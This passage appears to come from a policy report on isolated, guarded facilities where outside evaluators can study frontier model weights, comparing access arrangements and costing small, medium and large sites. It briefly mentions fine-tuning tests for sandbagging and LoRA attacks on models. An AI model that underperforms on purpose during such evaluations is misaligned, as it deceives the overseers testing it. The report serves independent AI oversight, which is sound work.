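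Developers differ in how much control they keep after such a deployment. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reported a court filing in which Anthropic said it could neither see how the government used a deployed model nor switch it off. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and had a reason to stress this. OpenAI, by contrast, says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and that it does not supply versions without safeguards.

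OpenAI's terms would rule out any test that uses a version of the model without refusals or keeps its questions hidden from the developer. The position Anthropic describes is closer to what an isolated facility requires.

Open models have fewer restrictions. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that lets US agencies train Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated machines and keep the resulting weights.

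| Deployment | Location of the weights | What users can do | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | Government supercomputer on a classified network | Send queries | Not public |
| Gemini on Cirrascale's server | Isolated server owned by Cirrascale or the customer | Send queries | Encryption blocks inspection |
| Claude on classified networks | Classified cloud | Send queries | None after deployment, according to Anthropic |
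| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Cloud | Send queries | OpenAI runs the safety software |
| Nemotron with Palantir | Agency's isolated machines | Run, train and keep the model | None over the agency's trained copies |

Isolated machines can run closed models, and they can give users full access to open ones. A safety facility would have to give researchers full access to closed models. The hardware and delivery methods exist, but developers would have to agree to let outsiders examine their models' internals, and someone would have to build the research software for those models.

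### Isambard as a measure of scale

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, shows the scale at which a government can build for AI research. It has 5,448 GH200 chips and more than 20 petabytes of fast storage, draws under 5 megawatts according to its designers, and was funded from a £225 million public investment. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its users. Isambard-AI is a shared research machine with ordinary network connections, so it does not show that an isolated facility could operate at that scale.

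Isambard's full size is a poor guide to how much compute interpretability research needs. The institute's largest published vLLM-Lens run used 20 GPUs, less than 0.4% of Isambard's total. Even the largest site specified below would have less than a tenth as many GPUs as Isambard.

### Four ways to arrange access

An isolated facility has three alternatives. Researchers could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, connected to the developer's computers. They could use a hardware enclave in a commercial cloud. Or they could use a remote research interface, which accepts code or requests over the internet and returns only permitted results.

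| Research or requirement | Isolated facility | Secure room at the developer | Hardware enclave in a cloud | Remote research interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | Yes | Yes | If the software exposes activations | If it accepts the researchers' own probes and vectors |
| Exploratory work on mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Within the permitted operations | Within the permitted operations |
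| Training sparse autoencoders | A few layers | Yes, on the developer's GPUs | Possible, but slower | Only if the developer runs the training |
| LoRA attacks | Yes | Yes | For models that fit on eight GPUs | If the developer turns off its data screening |
| Full fine-tuning of a frontier model | Only at the largest size | Yes | Not yet practical | If the developer offers it |
| Searching pretraining data | With an on-site index, or by approved query | Yes | By query | By query |
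| Keeping test questions from the developer | Yes, if evaluators control the machines | Difficult | Yes | No |

A secure room at the developer allows the widest range of research. The weights stay on site, the model runs on the software the developer's engineers wrote for it, and the training data and a very large cluster are already there. This would be the best choice if the only aim were to get the most experiments per dollar.

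Evaluators who work inside a developer's own facility are less independent. The developer decides who comes in, owns the machines that produce the evidence, and can probably see what the visitors type. A team that wants to compare models from three companies has to negotiate with all three and learn three sets of tools. An isolated facility is worth its extra cost when the evaluators' questions must stay secret, when several developers' models should be given the same tests, or when the people relying on the results don't trust a facility the developer controls.

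Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluation to remote evaluation because it gives full control over access to the weights and makes them harder to steal. Some of the threats they list for remote evaluations, such as stolen logins or access keys accidentally posted online, largely disappear when the computers have no outside connection. But they consider on-site evaluation unfeasible for now because no international authority has the power to inspect AI systems as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments may regard foreign evaluators as intruders or spies.

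That objection applies mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell themselves suggest voluntary on-site evaluations in the meantime, with deeper access than evaluators get today. The Los Alamos installation needed no treaty, because the company and the laboratory were in the same country and both wanted it. A shared international site would be much harder to arrange, because the developer's government would have to let the weights leave its territory or admit foreign researchers to work on them there. The first isolated facility will therefore probably be national and hold models from that country's developers, along with open-weight models from elsewhere.

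Tlaie and Farrell also recommend legal safeguards for visitors: confidentiality training, agreed terms of engagement, and nondisclosure clauses with stated penalties. They warn that these safeguards must not weaken whistleblower protections. A facility's contracts should therefore name someone outside the developer to whom visitors can report dangers, including details that export review would otherwise withhold.

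Hardware enclaves have improved since March 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell called them the most promising way to keep inputs private but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. In the Pour Demain test, interpretability tools have since run on a 744-billion-parameter model inside an enclave. *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), a monthly summary from Google Cloud, lists a new TPU system that supports confidential inference and fine-tuning, which Google's chips did not support a year earlier. Links between servers are also improving. Lagonsin reports that Google's air-gapped system can encrypt traffic between nodes at up to 100 gigabits per second. At Kimi K3's width, that is enough to pass about 870,000 residual-stream vectors a second, far more than pipeline parallelism would usually need.

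In an Alignment Forum post, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose guarded rooms, citing a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked in January 2024 after its French developer, Mistral, had shared it with business partners. A guarded room would make such leaks much harder without limiting auditors to an API.

Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a laptop with no working ports that serves only as a screen and keyboard for the developer's research system. Someone could still photograph the screen. At 5,000 characters per photograph and one photograph per second for eight hours a day, copying Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would take about 30 years, but copying a description of its architecture would take minutes. The laptop protects weights much better than trade secrets, so it suits developers mainly worried about theft of the whole model.

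The paper says guarded rooms will probably be good value but leaves estimating their cost to later work. It also leaves open how much productivity auditors would lose by working in one, giving 20%, a factor of two and a factor of ten as possibilities. Nobody seems to have measured this loss, which could matter more than the price of the GPUs.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that academics now broadly agree that deeper access allows better outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers. It attributes the gap between possible and existing systems partly to unfinished engineering and partly to disagreement about which evaluations need which access. The deployments at Los Alamos and on Google's servers have closed part of the engineering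 gap, since delivering a closed model to an isolated site is now routine enough that companies sell it.

### What the three sizes assume

The three sites below are for a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and use nodes of eight H200 GPUs. Their costs rest on round planning figures for late 2026, which a buyer should replace with suppliers' quotations:

- $400,000 per node, plus 15% for networking, ordinary servers and spare parts
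- $500 per terabyte of storage
- $15 million per megawatt for a guarded building with power and cooling, and at least $2 million for any site
- $250,000 a year for each technical employee and $90,000 for each guard
- 10% of the equipment's price each year for maintenance
- $0.15 per kilowatt-hour of electricity

An H200 node draws about 10 kW at full load. Storage, networking and other servers add roughly 20%, and cooling and electrical losses add another 30% to that total:

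site power = nodes × 10 kW × 1.2 × 1.3

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Probes and steering | LoRA and sparse autoencoders | Full fine-tuning and data attribution |
| Nodes | 5 | 16 | 64 |
| GPUs | 40 | 128 | 512 |
| Storage | 100 TB | 500 TB | 5,000 TB |
| Site power | 78 kW | 250 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Cooling | Air | Air, with water-cooled rack doors | Liquid piped to the chips |
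| Visiting researchers | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Technical staff | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Guards | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost to build and equip | $4.4 million | $11.4 million | $46.9 million |
| Running cost per year | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $9.9 million |
| Total over four years | $14.5 million | $29.3 million | $86.6 million |

The totals leave out land, the visitors' salaries and anything the developer charges. The guard numbers are based on the assumption that staffing one post day and night takes five people. The medium site needs a third reviewer because 20 researchers would generate about 90 hours of code and export review a week, more than two people can do.

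The allowance of almost 2 kW per GPU at these sites is probably generous, since Isambard draws less than 1 kW per chip. Liquid cooling accounts for some of the difference because it removes the need for large fans. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox that he had never expected to spend so much of his time on power and water.

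### A small site for probes and steering

Two of the five nodes run a shared copy of the model at 4-bit precision, two run a second copy for experiments that might crash it, and the fifth runs a mid-sized coding assistant. The storage holds the developer's post-training data, the three main checkpoints and the researchers' saved activations.

This is enough for probes, steering and activation oracles. If the developer lends a trained natural language autoencoder, it can replace the second copy. The two nodes can also run one LoRA job at a time, such as the fine-tuning test for sandbagging, or train a small sparse autoencoder like the 131,000-feature example.

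The small site cannot hold the model at 16 bits, because that takes six nodes. Unless the developer supplies software that computes gradients at 4 bits, researchers there cannot use gradients to search for harmful prompts, trace a behaviour to training examples, or check whether rounding has changed the activations they are studying. Training a million-feature dictionary on 8 billion activations would also need more storage than the site has.

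Staff account for about $8.8 million of the four-year cost and computing equipment for $2.4 million. An extra node would add about $0.7 million over four years, including electricity and maintenance but not building work. Six extra nodes, enough for a separate 16-bit copy, would add roughly 30% to the total. Saving money on GPUs at this size is therefore a false economy, because the guards and engineers cost the same even when the researchers can do less.

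### A medium site for LoRA and sparse autoencoders

The 16 nodes would divide as follows:

- four for two copies of the model at 4 bits
- six for a 16-bit copy that can compute gradients
- two for training sparse autoencoders
- two for LoRA
- two for a strong open-weight coding assistant

Storage would hold 8 billion activations from one layer (about 115 TB), a compressed index of the pretraining text (53 TB) and the developer's files (up to 40 TB). The remaining space would hold results, backups and a second layer's activations.

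Training a million-feature dictionary for one layer would take about two and a half days on its two nodes. Computing a gradient for every example in 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data would take about 14 hours on the six nodes with the 16-bit copy. A team could therefore produce a list of suspect training examples within a week of noticing a strange behaviour, if the data and tools were ready.

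The site cannot fully fine-tune the model, because the training state alone would fill 40 nodes. It could barely fine-tune a 1-trillion-parameter model, and only if every other job stopped. Evaluators limited to LoRA could provide little evidence that some dangerous knowledge has been permanently removed. An attack using the $1 million computing budget discussed earlier would also occupy all 128 GPUs for 65 days.

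If hardware encryption is on, hooked runs with current tools would take about a third longer. The medium site has enough spare time to absorb this, and queuing jobs overnight would make good use of that time.

### A large site for full fine-tuning and data attribution

Forty-eight of the 64 nodes can hold the training state for full fine-tuning, with about 24 GB per GPU left for activations and working space. The other 16 can do the medium site's work. Reinforcement learning on every weight usually needs at least 56 TB, so it would need the whole cluster. The $1 million attack would then take 16 days.

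The large site has 5,000 TB of storage mainly to hold the 3,400 TB of saved states that MAGIC needs for a long full fine-tuning run.

Attribution over the full pretraining data is still infeasible because, at the speed assumed earlier, it would occupy all 512 GPUs for almost three years.

Full fine-tuning also makes poor use of so much hardware. Training Kimi K3 on a billion tokens would take a little over an hour on 384 GPUs, or four and a half hours if they ran at 10% of their peak speed. Over four years, the large site costs about $57 million more than the medium one. If that money paid only for one such test a week, each test would cost about $275,000. Renting the same GPU time would cost under $9,000.

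The better plan is usually to build the medium site and negotiate a few weeks a year in a secure room at the developer, which already has a large enough cluster. Evaluators would bring test material they can risk revealing and keep the most sensitive tests for the facility. The large site makes sense for a government that expects to run long reinforcement learning attacks on several developers' models, because those attacks would keep the GPUs busy.

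### What isolation adds to the price

If the GPUs are busy half the time, each hour of use costs about $21 at the small site, $13 at the medium one and $10 at the large one, compared with the $5 assumed earlier for renting. The difference covers guards, reviewers, the building and idle time, so a second shift of researchers would lower the cost more than a discount on servers.

Slowing researchers down could be just as expensive. Twenty visiting researchers at $250,000 a year each cost their employers $5 million a year. If working inside the facility made them 20% less productive, the loss would be worth $1 million a year. If it made them ten times slower, the loss would be $4.5 million, as much as the medium site's running cost. The loss depends heavily on how much of the work they can finish on stand-in models before they arrive. A facility should measure the slowdown in its first year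 by having the same team run the same experiment on an open model inside and outside.

### A model five times larger

A model with 14 trillion parameters would need much more hardware for every kind of work.

| | 2.8 trillion parameters | 14 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at 4 bits | 2 nodes | 7 nodes |
| One copy at 16 bits | 6 nodes | 26 nodes |
| Minimum for full fine-tuning | 40 nodes | 199 nodes |

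The small site could not load such a model. The medium site could run two copies at 4 bits and keep two nodes for the coding assistant, so it could do only what the small site does now. The large site could do the medium site's work, with a 16-bit copy, LoRA and sparse autoencoders. Full fine-tuning would need three times as many GPUs as the large site has.

Jobs would also take longer. If the number of active parameters also grew fivefold, each pass through the model would need about five times the computation. The size of activation files depends on the model's width, which might not grow as fast, so the planned storage is the resource most likely to still be enough.

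A facility can prepare for larger models by building more power and cooling capacity than it needs at first. For the medium site, doubling that capacity would add about $3.75 million, or 13% of the four-year cost. Adding it later would mean bringing construction crews into a guarded site where the weights are already in use.

### Ageing hardware

Supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five to six years and now last three to five, according to Vox. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest systems in late 2026, so a facility ordering now should compare it with the B300 servers that Google offers for air-gapped use. A B300 server has about 2.1 TB of GPU memory, almost twice as much as an H200 node, and can hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits by itself. Each server draws about 14 kW, so the medium site's power supply could run 11 of them, with 23 TB of memory in total, compared with 18 TB for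 the site's 16 H200 nodes.

Rack-sized systems such as Nvidia's NVL72 draw more than 100 kW per cabinet and need liquid cooling. The medium site should therefore have cooling pipes and strong floors from the start, even if its first servers are air-cooled.

Buying half the nodes when the facility opens and half two years later would spread the risk. The old H200s could still run stand-in models, coding assistants and small training jobs. Staff would have to check the new servers against the developer's reference set before comparing activations across the two generations. The facility should not count on selling old equipment, because it would have to destroy any drive that had held weights, and the developer might ask it to destroy whole servers too.

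The developer could also supply the hardware. Cirrascale already works this way with its sealed Gemini server, which it replaces with each new model. A safety facility could provide the building, guards and power, while each developer brought servers large enough for its own model and took them away afterwards. Developers know what they plan to build, and they would bear much of the risk of larger models and ageing chips. The servers would need software that lets researchers read and change activations, which the current product blocks. Evaluators would also have to inspect hardware they didn't choose and make sure it held no trace of their tests when it left.
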